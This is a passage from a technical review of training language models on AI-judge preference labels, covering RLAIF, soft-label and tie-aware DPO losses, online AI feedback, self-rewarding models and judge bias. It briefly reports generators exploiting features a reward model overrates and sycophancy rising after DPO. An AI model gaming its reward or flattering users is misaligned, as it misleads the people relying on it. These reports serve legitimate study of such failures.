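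## Turning an AI judge's verdict into a training label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how to derive labels from the probabilities that a language model gives to two options, an approach Bai and colleagues also used. The judges came from PaLM 2, a family of Google language models, and had no special training for judging.

### One pair through the recipe

The prompt begins with instructions. For summaries, the basic version tells the model that it is an expert rater and should output 1 or 2 to indicate the better summary. A detailed version also defines coherence, accuracy and coverage, much as guidelines for human raters do. A few solved examples can follow. The prompt ends with the original text, the two candidates and an unfinished line, "Preferred Summary=".

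Before asking for a verdict, Lee and colleagues have the judge explain which of two summaries is better. They then add the explanation to the prompt, restore the unfinished line, and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. In one of their pairs, the text is a Reddit post by someone who worries that their long-distance girlfriend will meet someone else when she starts college. Summary 1 misstates this as insecurity "due to lack of college graduation", while Summary 2 gets it right. The judge chose Summary 2, but its explanation included the false claim that Summary 1 describes the girlfriend as a graduate.

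Suppose the judge gives the token for Summary 1 a probability of 0.36 and the token for Summary 2 a probability of 0.39, with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing by their sum gives Summary 2 a probability of 0.52. Judges often favour one position, so Lee and colleagues repeat the procedure with the summaries in reverse order. Suppose Summary 2 now gets 0.60 and Summary 1 gets 0.08, so Summary 2's probability after division is 0.88. The average of the two runs, 0.70, is the soft label.

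The recipe averages probabilities rather than verdicts, and the choice matters. If the two runs had given Summary 2 probabilities of 0.45 and 0.95, the verdicts would cancel out, but the average probability would be 0.70. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the difference with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and a prompt that allowed ties. On RewardBench, a set of pairs with known preferred answers, accuracy was 73.1% when the runs were averaged before taking a verdict and 56.7% when a verdict was taken from each run first, counting a tie as half right.

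Lee and colleagues estimated that both runs together cost about $0.06 per pair at GPT-4's 2023 prices, and that a human label cost $0.67.

### Which prompts and judges agree with people

To compare prompts, Lee and colleagues rounded each soft label to a plain winner and counted how often it matched a person's choice. They used 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task:

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
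|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Basic, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Basic, written reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, written reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, written reasoning, two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Having the judge write out its reasoning helped on all three tasks with the basic instructions, but made almost no difference on dialogue with the detailed ones. Examples helped only with harmlessness. Adding eight examples to the detailed instructions cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

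The best prompt for each task beat the basic one by 1.9, 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points. The true gains are probably smaller, because each percentage has a standard error of about 0.8 points and the best of about ten prompts was picked on the same pairs used to measure its gain. Lee and colleagues also note that human raters agree with each other on 73% to 77% of the summary data. That comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is, because its 78.0% agreement comes only from pairs on which the human rater was confident.

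Judge size mattered far more than wording. Agreement on summaries rose from 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model, to 73.8% for S and 78.0% for L, the largest. Position bias may explain much of this. When the two summaries were swapped, XS picked the same position again for 56% of pairs, compared with 21% for S and 18% for L. If the averaged label is right only half the time on such pairs, XS must have been right on about 79% of the others and L on about 84%, which shrinks the gap between them from 15 points to 5. The averaged labels are probably right somewhat more often than that, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

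### Training on a soft label

Rounding 0.7 to a plain win discards the judge's doubt. Lee and colleagues keep it by training their reward model with the cross-entropy loss. For a soft label $p$, this is

$$L=-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss counts the pair as a win with weight $p$ and as a loss with weight $1-p$. Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta)-p$, so it is lowest where the model's probability equals the label, at $\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a label of 0.7, that is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. A model with a reward difference of 1.2 gives the preferred summary a probability of 0.77, which is too high, so training pulls the difference back towards 0.85. With a hard label, training would keep pushing it up, and a target margin would make the push stronger. In the table, a positive number means that training widens the reward difference:

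| Reward difference | Soft label of 0.7 | Hard label | Hard label, margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | +0.47 | +0.77 | +0.90 |
| 0 | +0.20 | +0.50 | +0.73 |
| 0.85 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.54 |
| 1.2 | −0.07 | +0.23 | +0.45 |
| 4 | −0.28 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

The same loss works in DPO, where researchers call it conservative DPO. It gives each pair a finite target, which a hard label does not, even with a margin.

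A soft label is only as accurate as the judge's probabilities, though. If 77% of people prefer an answer and the judge gives it 0.99, the target log-odds are 4.6 instead of 1.2. Written reasoning makes such extreme labels more likely, because the judge then tends to put nearly all its probability on the answer its explanation favored. When GPT-4o compared pairs from RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that reasoning cut the average standard deviation of its verdicts from 0.065 to 0.002, which makes the labels almost hard. It also lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 88.6%, but it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%. Lee and colleagues round every label before comparing it with a person's choice, so their agreement rates can't be used to detect overconfidence.

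Matching the judge's probabilities may not produce the best generator either. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes an alternative, GDPO, that multiplies the reward difference by the strength of the preference:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\Delta\big)$$

With $p=1$ this loss is plain DPO, and with $p=0.5$ the pair has no effect. A label of $p=0.7$ multiplies the difference by 0.4, which weakens the push toward the preferred output but never reverses it. With that label and a difference of 1.2, the push is +0.15.

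On popular preference datasets, most soft labels from PaLM 2-L fell between 0.95 and 1, so the experiments added closer pairs. In one dataset, a small PaLM 2 model learned to write plans for everyday tasks such as going to the cinema. It beat PaLM 2-L's plans in 83.2% of comparisons when trained on hard labels, 76.0% with conservative DPO and 85.5% with GDPO. Against GPT-4's plans, the figures were 66.2%, 35.7% and 72.4%. PaLM 2-L both labelled the pairs and graded the plans, which helps any method that follows its preferences closely. However, conservative DPO followed its probabilities most closely and still did worst.

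The paper attributes this to the trained model always writing its most probable next token. Fitting the judge's probabilities accurately can leave a mediocre answer the most probable if the model favoured it before training, whereas the other two losses keep raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's. A smaller $\beta$ would also move conservative DPO's optimum further from the reference model, so part of its deficit may come from the choice of $\beta$ rather than the soft labels.

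### Scoring one output or comparing two

A judge can score each output alone instead of comparing outputs. Scoring takes fewer runs when there are many candidates. Five outputs need five runs, while comparing every pair in both orders needs twenty. Scoring also removes position bias and provides the score gaps that margins such as ODPO's require.

Stronger judges seem to benefit from seeing both outputs. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of RewardBench pairs when it compared the two answers and 88.0% when it scored each one separately. Llama-3.1-8B did better when scoring separately (79.3%) than when comparing (74.2%). The task also matters. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), neither method was consistently better, partly because many judges gave every reply the same score. In *References Improve LLM Alignment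 in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), giving judges a reference answer when they scored outputs separately raised the average accuracy of 11 open models from 67.8% to 73.6%.

When an AI judge gives two answers the same score, the probabilities it assigns to the other scores can still reveal a preference. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, and Llama's in 35%. Wang and colleagues averaged all nine scores, weighted by their probabilities. On the tied pairs, this average identified the right answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

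The opposite error occurs when a prompt forces a choice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10. It still picked winners when it had to compare them, but on many questions with almost no score gap, its choice changed when it repeated the comparison. A single forced verdict on such a pair turns a probable tie into a hard label.

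### What to do with ties

Developers usually discard ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the Llama 3 team dropped pairs with similar answers and that the Qwen2 team kept only the best and worst of several answers. Their own tests supported this practice for plain DPO, which did worse on translation and summarization when they added near-ties with one answer labeled the winner.

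They then replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that allow ties. In the one by Rao and Kupper (1967), a judge declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(\Delta-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{tie})=1-\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)-\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

For a pair with a winner, this gives the constant-margin loss again, with $\alpha$ as the margin. It also turns the probability that the margin removes from both wins into the probability of a tie. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha=\log 3$, about 1.1, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. If the reward difference is 1.2, a win label increases it with a weight of 0.47, and a tie label decreases it with a weight of 0.43. A soft label of 0.5 in the cross-entropy loss would also pull the difference towards zero, but with a weight of only 0.27.

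The other model, by Davidson (1970), makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. This keeps the ratio of the win probabilities at $e^\Delta$, as in Bradley-Terry.

For the translation tests, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. They labelled the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Training on both kinds of pair with either tie-aware loss gave about the same quality as plain DPO on clear pairs alone, but kept the model closer to the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. On unseen ties, the reward differences had a standard deviation of 13.2 for plain DPO and 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version, so plain DPO had learned strong preferences between translations that BLEURT rated almost equal.

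If the data contains no tie labels, a method has to estimate which pairs are ties. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) does this using the generator's reward difference. When the difference is far above its running average, the loss mostly keeps the label, and when it is far below, the loss mostly reverses the label. Near the average, the loss gives more weight to a term that pulls the difference towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO and phases in these corrections.

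PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, averaged over 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, and the next-best method won 55.5%. The lead was smaller when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded Qwen2.5-7B's answers on AlpacaEval 2, where PLC-DPO won 56.75% and another method, ROPO, won 56.5%. Like gamma-PO, PLC-DPO uses the generator's current ranking to decide which labels are wrong, but it is riskier because it can reverse a correct label that the generator has not learned yet.

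### Pooling several judges

Votes from several judges also produce soft labels. If two of three judges prefer an answer, the label is 0.67 and the target difference is 0.69. If all three agree, the label is hard. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), each judge compares the answers in both orders and reconciles its two verdicts into a win, a loss or a tie. A tie can count as half a vote.

Pooling verdicts improves labels only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 84% of the time, but if their errors are identical, it stays at 75%. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs drawn from 19 judges agreed on 76.7% of preferences when each judge gave a single reading. Two judges with independent errors would agree on only 62.5% if each were right 75% of the time, and each would have to be right about 87%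 of the time for them to agree on 76.7%. The judges therefore probably share some mistakes. Developers of image generators also pool scoring models and face the same limitation.

Sampling one judge repeatedly does little to correct errors that the samples share, and it can make the labels worse. Lee and colleagues randomly sampled 16 explanations per pair and averaged the resulting labels. Agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at the lowest sampling temperature and to 72.8% at the highest. They suspect that random sampling produced worse explanations than always taking the most probable token.

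### Labelling fresh outputs during training

Most preference datasets are complete before training begins, and their answers often come from a different model. As the generator changes, the labels increasingly apply to answers it would no longer write. An AI judge is fast enough to label new answers as the generator produces them. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this online AI feedback, or OAIF. At each step, the current generator writes two answers to a prompt, a judge compares them in both orders, and DPO or a similar loss updates the generator. The answers and the verdict depend on the generator's parameters, but the gradient treats them as fixed data, so the update is computed as in ordinary DPO.

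Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2 XS with PaLM 2 L as the judge. Human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO on 64% of summaries and offline DPO on 8%, with ties on the rest. On helpful dialogue, they preferred online DPO by 59% to 20%. The offline version started to overfit its fixed dataset after about 3,500 steps, while the online version kept improving. The online answers were longer, which raters often like, but they also scored higher than other models' answers of similar length.

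This comparison changed both who supplied the labels and when they were collected, since offline DPO used existing human labels. Tests with smaller judges suggest that fresh answers alone are not enough. With Gemini Pro as the grader, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons when the judge was PaLM 2 L, but in only 47% with PaLM 2 S and 36% with PaLM 2 XS.

*CroCo* (2026) found the opposite when a fixed reward model supplied the labels. On Danish tasks, offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B's average score by about 0.6, while online DPO left it within 0.2 of the starting point. The paper argues that online training lets the generator exploit features that the reward model overrates. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, online DPO with reward-model labels won fewer than 30% of comparisons against OAIF, which uses a language-model judge. Neither result isolates the cause, but both are reasons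 for caution about using a fixed reward model as an online judge.

OAIF lets developers change the training target by editing the judge's prompt. When Guo and colleagues asked the judge to prefer answers that were "helpful and very short", the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. The human quality score also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, though it stayed above that of the untrained starting model. The main drawback is the number of judgements required. A visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 steps of 128 pairs each, or 256,000 pairs, and the judge had to read each pair twice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses a similar set-up with several fresh candidates per prompt and, like Guo and colleagues, a different judge for the final evaluation.

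### Using the judge's score as the reward

OAIF still reduces the judge's judgment to a winner and a loser. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes this as a bottleneck and trains on numerical rewards from the judge instead. Lee and colleagues also train on the judge's numerical rewards in direct-RLAIF, which uses reinforcement learning without preference pairs or a reward model.

The generator writes one answer, and the judge's prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10. As with the labels "1" and "2", Lee and colleagues use the probabilities of the score tokens and not just the most probable score:

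$$s(y|x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i|y,x)$$

If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the weighted score is 7.1. Lee and colleagues then rescale it to between −1 and 1, which gives a reward of about 0.36 if the rescaling is linear. A second answer with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for the same scores has a weighted score of 7.4 and a reward of 0.42. The extra precision matters because reinforcement learning can amplify small gaps. Lee and colleagues' objective weights the reward by 0.95 and the KL penalty by 0.05, so the best generator multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by $e^{19\times0.067}$, or about 3.5.

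Direct-RLAIF has no reward model to become unreliable as the generator changes, but the judge has to run on every answer during training. Lee and colleagues used the small PaLM 2 XS as the judge to limit the computation. In 60% of comparisons, human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from ordinary RLAIF with a judge of the same size. Lee and colleagues attribute this to using the judge's scores directly and avoiding a reward model that becomes outdated. Less position bias may also have contributed. When XS compared summaries, its choice often depended on their order, which can't happen when it scores one summary at a time.

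## What training on AI labels achieves in language models

Lee and colleagues designed their labelling method to test whether AI labels could replace human ones. They had PaLM 2 L relabel pairs of Reddit summaries and pairs of chatbot replies that people had already compared. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a separate copy of the small PaLM 2 XS with reinforcement learning.

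People judged the results. Three raters ranked each set of answers, over about 2,000 sets in all, and ties were not allowed. The baseline was the generator before preference tuning. Both trained generators wrote longer summaries than the baseline (about 160 characters against 132), so Lee and colleagues also estimated what the win rates would have been at equal length:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
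|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| RLAIF with PaLM 2 XS as judge, over baseline | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct-RLAIF with PaLM 2 XS as judge, over baseline | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |

Training on AI labels worked about as well as training on human labels. Roughly half of the improvement in summaries came from their length, which inflated the results of both methods by the same amount. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after correcting for length.

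For harmlessness, raters marked each reply as harmful or harmless on its own, because many pairs of replies were equally safe. They rated 88% of RLAIF's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. It is unclear why AI labels did better here. Better prediction of human choices doesn't explain it, since the reward model trained on AI labels matched those choices on 69.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 72.1% for the one trained on human labels.

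The reward models differed more in accuracy on the other two tasks (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness), yet the generators trained on them tied. When Lee and colleagues compared two labelling prompts for summaries, raters preferred the generator trained with the more detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% at equal length, although its reward model was less accurate. A reward model's accuracy on human labels is therefore a poor guide to how good the trained generator will be.

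Combining human and AI labels did not help. A generator trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for one trained on human labels alone, which is not a significant difference. But AI labels are much cheaper, so a developer with a fixed budget could buy many more of them, an option Lee and colleagues did not test.

They also did not test the simpler option of having PaLM 2 L write the summaries and training the small model to reproduce them.

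### Imitating the judge

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison on chatbots in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They distinguish the teacher, which writes example answers, from the critic, which chooses between answers. Open-source developers at the time usually fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preferences from GPT-4. Any improvement in the second step might come from the preferences, or simply from GPT-4 being a better model than GPT-3.5.

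Their version of the pipeline used prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. They fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, because further examples had barely improved Llama 7B. For the other 90%, they paired an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the fine-tuned model, had a critic model (GPT-4 or Claude) choose between them, and ran DPO on the choices. For comparison, they fine-tuned models on the critic's own answers to all the prompts, without using preferences. The critic then graded all the resulting models on AlpacaEval by comparing their answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

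Training on AI preferences raised the win rate by more than 10 points for some models, but only modestly for Llama 7B with GPT-4's feedback. For every model, however, fine-tuning alone on answers written by the critic (the model that gives the feedback) matched or beat fine-tuning followed by preference training. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers used for fine-tuning, preference training added little or nothing.

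Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simulated generator that chooses among 100 possible answers. Its choices centre on the 40th percentile of quality, and the teacher's centre on the 80th. Training on perfectly accurate preferences between the generator's own answers improves it, but almost none of those answers are as good as the teacher's. Imitating the teacher moves the generator directly to the teacher's level. A smaller $\beta$ would let preference training move the generator further from its starting point, but only by relying on reward estimates for answers that the data barely covers. If the generator sometimes writes answers better than the teacher's, preference training has the advantage over imitation because it can favour those answers.

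They also suspected that some models cannot make much use of preferences. To check, they trained Llama 7B on pairs built from Mistral 7B's answers and Mistral on pairs built from Llama's. Swapping the data changed each model's win rate by 2.6 points, and Mistral stayed more than 20 points ahead of Llama on either dataset.

Using GPT-4 as both critic and grader should give preference training an advantage, since the models are tested on the same preferences they were trained to satisfy, so its failure to win is more striking. However, GPT-4 may also favour answers that resemble its own, which would help the models that imitate it, and no people graded the answers. The pipeline also labelled each pair only once. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, labelling fresh answers during training worked much better than using a fixed dataset. Doing so would also ease the shortage of good answers that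 the simulation illustrates.

Sharma and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to human feedback. Because people find choosing easier than writing, their choices can contain information that their own example answers lack. For a language model, writing an answer can take less computation than comparing two, because the model must read both to compare them.

### Judges that have little to teach

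When the judge writes no better than the generator, imitation can't explain the generator's gains. Lee and colleagues' small judge, PaLM 2 XS, was the same size as the model trained on its labels. After controlling for length, that model's summaries did as well against the baseline as those of a model trained on the large judge's labels. In the direct-RLAIF experiment on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting generator were the same model.

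The small judge matched people's choices on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but the reward model trained on its labels matched them on 66.4% of held-out pairs. A model can become more accurate than its labels if many of the label errors are unrelated to the content of the answers, as with position bias. These errors tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, while the judge's weak tendency to favor better summaries accumulates.

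Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a judge with 125 million parameters to train generators with up to 13 billion. They trained the judge by DPO on part of Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The judge then labelled the remaining pairs by choosing the answer with the higher DPO reward. For comparison, they trained the same generators on the original human labels for those pairs.

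For a 1.3-billion-parameter generator, scores from a separate reward model averaged 4.81 with the small judge's labels and 4.67 with human labels over five random splits of the data. That gap is well within the variation between runs. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, it preferred those from training on each kind of label about half the time.

The judge had matched the human label on only 60.6% of pairs. To see what its mistakes did, Tao and Li trained on different parts of the data and compared the effect with mistakes made at random:

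| Labels used for training | Match with human labels | Gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge, all pairs | 60.6% | +2.61 |
| Small judge, only pairs where it matched people | 100% | +2.56 |
| Small judge, only pairs where it contradicted people | 0% | +1.79 |
| Human labels, 39.4% reversed at random | 60.6% | +1.69 |
| Only the randomly reversed labels | 0% | −0.69 |

The judge's mistakes did far less damage than the same number of random ones, mostly because they occurred on pairs where the wrong choice was, on average, only slightly worse. Human-preferred answers scored about 1.5 points higher than rejected ones on average, so reversing a label at random usually teaches the generator to prefer a clearly worse answer. When the judge disagreed with people, its choice scored only 0.36 points lower on average and scored higher in 44.3% of cases. The agreement rate doesn't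 reflect this difference because it counts every mistake equally.

The gain of 1.79 still looks too large for pairs whose preferred answers were slightly worse on average. Part of it probably comes from imitation, since Tao and Li fine-tuned each generator on the preferred answers before running DPO and included the effect of that step in the gain. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the gain with human labels fell from 2.41 to 1.55.

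This small judge had been trained on human labels for the same kind of pairs, which may be why it did better than GPT-4 working from a prompt alone. Results stayed close to those obtained with human labels even when only a sixteenth of the dataset had human labels for training the judge. However, people did not rate the final answers, and the scoring model may share some of the judge's preferences.

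### Models that judge their own answers

Self-rewarding language models score their own answers. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 2024 version, which used these scores to create preference pairs for DPO. Later work found that biases can build up this way. If a model overrates a certain style, training makes it write more in that style, and no outside judge corrects it.

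Ye and colleagues reduced the room for bias by giving the model a detailed marking scheme. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, each with about 11 criteria from physicians, and had Qwen3-32B check its answers against each criterion. The points from these checks became the reward for reinforcement learning, so this method doesn't use a pairwise loss.

Training used 4,000 conversations, and testing used the 1,000 hardest, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The model's test score rose from 0.147 to 0.446 when a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B graded its answers during training, and to 0.486 when the model graded its own. With more randomness in the grading, self-grading raised the score to 0.500, above GPT-5's 0.462. The model also became slightly better at grading, but its answers grew longer and less clear.

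Much of the medical knowledge came from the criteria. When Ye and colleagues replaced the physicians' material with synthetic data, the gains shrank. The result shows that a model can apply good criteria to its own outputs, which is a weaker ability than judging well without them.

Judging its own answers can still help a model without outside knowledge if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe self-improvement as making a model's behaviour consistent with its own evaluations. Direct-RLAIF's 66% win rate on helpful dialogue, with one model both writing and judging answers during training, fits that account.

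### The judge's knowledge or the contrast between answers

A model can learn from a preference pair even if neither answer is good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show this with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. The model had learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond three headings. Training on the reversed pairs reduced the average from 5.9 to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

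They then tested whether a judge was necessary at all. Tülu 3, an openly documented 2024 recipe, had used GPT-4o to score answers from large models, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept its prompts and starting model, but took every preferred answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with no judge. These are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Average score |
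|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs, scored by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |

GPT-4o's labels matched the rule "the larger model wins" on 80.5% of the pairs, and correcting the rest to match GPT-4o brought no benefit. In the last row, training improved the starting model even though the model that wrote the preferred answers scored 11 points below it.

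Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its strength $\alpha$ is the cosine of its angle to the correct direction. Training on the pairs moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. For a well-chosen amount of training, the student improves if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,e$$

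where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the strengths of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, and $e$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points along the student's own errors. With strengths of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8, the models classify about 60%, 53% and 80% of cases correctly. The left side is 0.072, so the student improves as long as $e$ is below 0.09. If the errors are unrelated, $e$ is close to zero in high dimensions. Language models trained on similar text probably share errors, which makes the condition harder to meet than the theorem suggests.

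Training on preference pairs doesn't always help. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, benchmark scores rose with the quality gap between the answers until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training a model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion one made it worse. The likelihood of both answers fell during this training, so Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good answers because slightly better ones existed.

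These experiments remove most of the judge's knowledge, but they still require knowing which side of the pair is better on average. When Geng and colleagues reversed the preference between Llama 8B's answers and Llama 3B's, the 8B model got worse. Model size indicates which side is better in these pairs, but it can't when both answers come from the same generator, as they do in online training. In that setting, Guo and colleagues' results depended heavily on the size of the judge. Lee and colleagues' summary pairs often came from different models, which may be why a weak judge was good enough. A capable judge seems to help most when the candidates are close in quality.

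Sharma and colleagues' results also fit this view. GPT-4 improved their models at least as much through example answers as through preferences. Preference training has a clearer advantage when no better answers are available to imitate.

### AI labels in recent recipes

Most of the judges above are several generations old. PaLM 2, GPT-4 and the first Claude date from 2023, and the 125-million-parameter judge from 2022. Stronger judges may give better labels, but they also write better answers for other models to imitate, so Sharma and colleagues' comparison has to be repeated as models improve.

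*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, including all the training data, and compares DPO with further fine-tuning. For the versions that reason at length before answering, the team took preferred answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts, without using a judge. A 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks before this step. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered its average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

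Imitation therefore did worse here, although Qwen3 32B itself scored 83.2 on the same benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues think Qwen3 32B's answers were weaker than the examples already used to train the model, some of which came from the much larger DeepSeek R1. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues started with poor examples and had a much better teacher available.

Olmo 3's developers avoided a judge at this step partly because judging works best with candidates from many different models, and few open models published their full reasoning. They did use a judge for the versions that answer directly. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the dataset for those versions combines 125,000 pairs labelled by model size, 125,000 judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Ettinger and colleagues report that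 the size-labelled and GPT-judged pairs brought complementary gains.

Training on the judged pairs alone also produced less sycophancy, or going along with the user's view, than training on the size-labelled pairs alone. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophancy more than doubled after DPO. A larger model's answers differ from a smaller one's in many ways besides quality, and the generator learns all of these differences. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies this risk for data in which the same two models write every pair. Its average gains over several such pairings were small, at 0.55 percentage points for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and 0.14 for Mistral-7B-Instruct in one set of tests.

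Olmo 3 uses an AI judge again in the reinforcement learning that follows DPO. Programs check the answers to mathematics, coding and precise instruction-following tasks. For general chat, Qwen3 32B scores each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes alongside a reference answer. Chat makes up about 20% of the prompts for the reasoning models and 29% for the other models. When the developers trained only on precise instructions, the model followed them better but its chat answers got worse. Adding the judged chat prompts and the other tasks prevented that decline.

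Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also judges its own answers. Ye and colleagues describe it as comparing answers in pairs against a limited set of written criteria. Neither recipe relies on an AI judge for everything. Olmo 3's developers use programs where an answer can be checked, model size where the contrast is large, and the judge mainly for open-ended answers, which programs can't check.

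## How accurate and consistent language-model judges are

How much a judge's wrong verdict harms training depends on why the judge erred. A single accuracy figure does not show this, so it helps to separate four properties of a judge. Agreement with people is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer that people preferred. Stability means that the judge gives the same verdict when it repeats a comparison. Consistency between pairs means that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Freedom from systematic bias means that features unrelated to quality, such as an answer's position in the prompt, do not push verdicts in one direction.

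A judge can be accurate, consistent or unbiased without being all three. One that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict every time, and its verdicts never contradict each other because length puts all answers in a single order. But it is wrong whenever the better answer is shorter. A judge that tosses a coin has no bias towards length or position, but it agrees with people only half the time and often contradicts itself.

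### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that 100 error-free labels on a pair would split 77 to 23, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.2. Now let each label flip with a probability of 20%, whichever answer it favours. If $p$ is the original share of labels for an answer and $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, the new share is

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

The preferred answer loses about 15 of its 77 labels and gains about 5 from the other answer, which leaves it with about 66. The reward difference that best fits a 66–34 split is 0.67.

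A biased judge can get just as many labels wrong with a different result. Suppose 20 of the 100 labels change again, but every change favours the longer answer. The table shows the reward difference, A's reward minus B's, that minimises the loss in each case:

| Error-free labels for A | No errors | 20% random flips | 20 labels move to A, the longer answer | 20 labels move to B, the longer answer |
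|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| 60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| 77 | 1.21 | 0.67 | 3.48 | 0.28 |

Randomly flipping labels shrinks the reward difference but doesn't change its sign, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. The generator still learns the right direction, but more slowly. On a close pair, the preference for the better answer is 60% as large as before, so detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many labels. Bias changes the preference being learned, and collecting more labels doesn't correct it. In the second row, bias reverses a 60–40 preference.

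Judges waver most on close pairs, so their random errors are not spread evenly. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe a model in which a rater's reliability multiplies the reward difference inside the sigmoid. Halving the reliability reduces a difference of 1.2 to 0.6, but it barely affects verdicts on pairs with a very large difference.

### Agreement and stability

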